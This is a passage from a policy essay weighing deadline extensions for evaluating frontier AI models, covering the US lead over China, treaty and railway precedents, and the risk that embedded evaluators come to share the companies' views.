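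A deadline that binds only American companies may help their foreign rivals. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. A wait of 60 to 90 days equals between a sixth and a half of that lead, but the lead would shrink by less than that, because during the wait a developer could still sell the new model, use it for safety research and build the next one with older tools. The wait would apply to every major model, however, so the lost time could add up. Amodei would offset it with tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger protection against theft. The ozone treaty's trade measures are a precedent for discouraging countries from staying outside a rule, but they followed an international agreement, and there is none here.

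### Objections to extensions

A single dangerous model could do permanent harm during an extension, so some safety advocates would refuse any. They are right about a plain postponement such as the EU's, but their objection is much weaker when the extension bars companies from releasing stronger models, because the untested products are then similar to ones already in public use. Some risk remains, because people may find new ways to misuse a model long after its release.

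Kleit's model also suggests that granting relief once makes companies expect it again. The railways are the main evidence that this need not happen. Congress set the terms of the final two years in the same law that granted the first three and never reopened them. But this is only one case, and the railways were not becoming much more powerful while they waited.

The hardest objection is that the whole extension depends on reports from evaluators, who may come to share a company's view of what is reasonable after working inside it for years with an employee's access. Rotating evaluators between companies and letting them report directly to the Center would both help. But supervisors had examiners inside the large banks before 2008, and the banks still entered the crisis with far too little capital to cover their trading losses.
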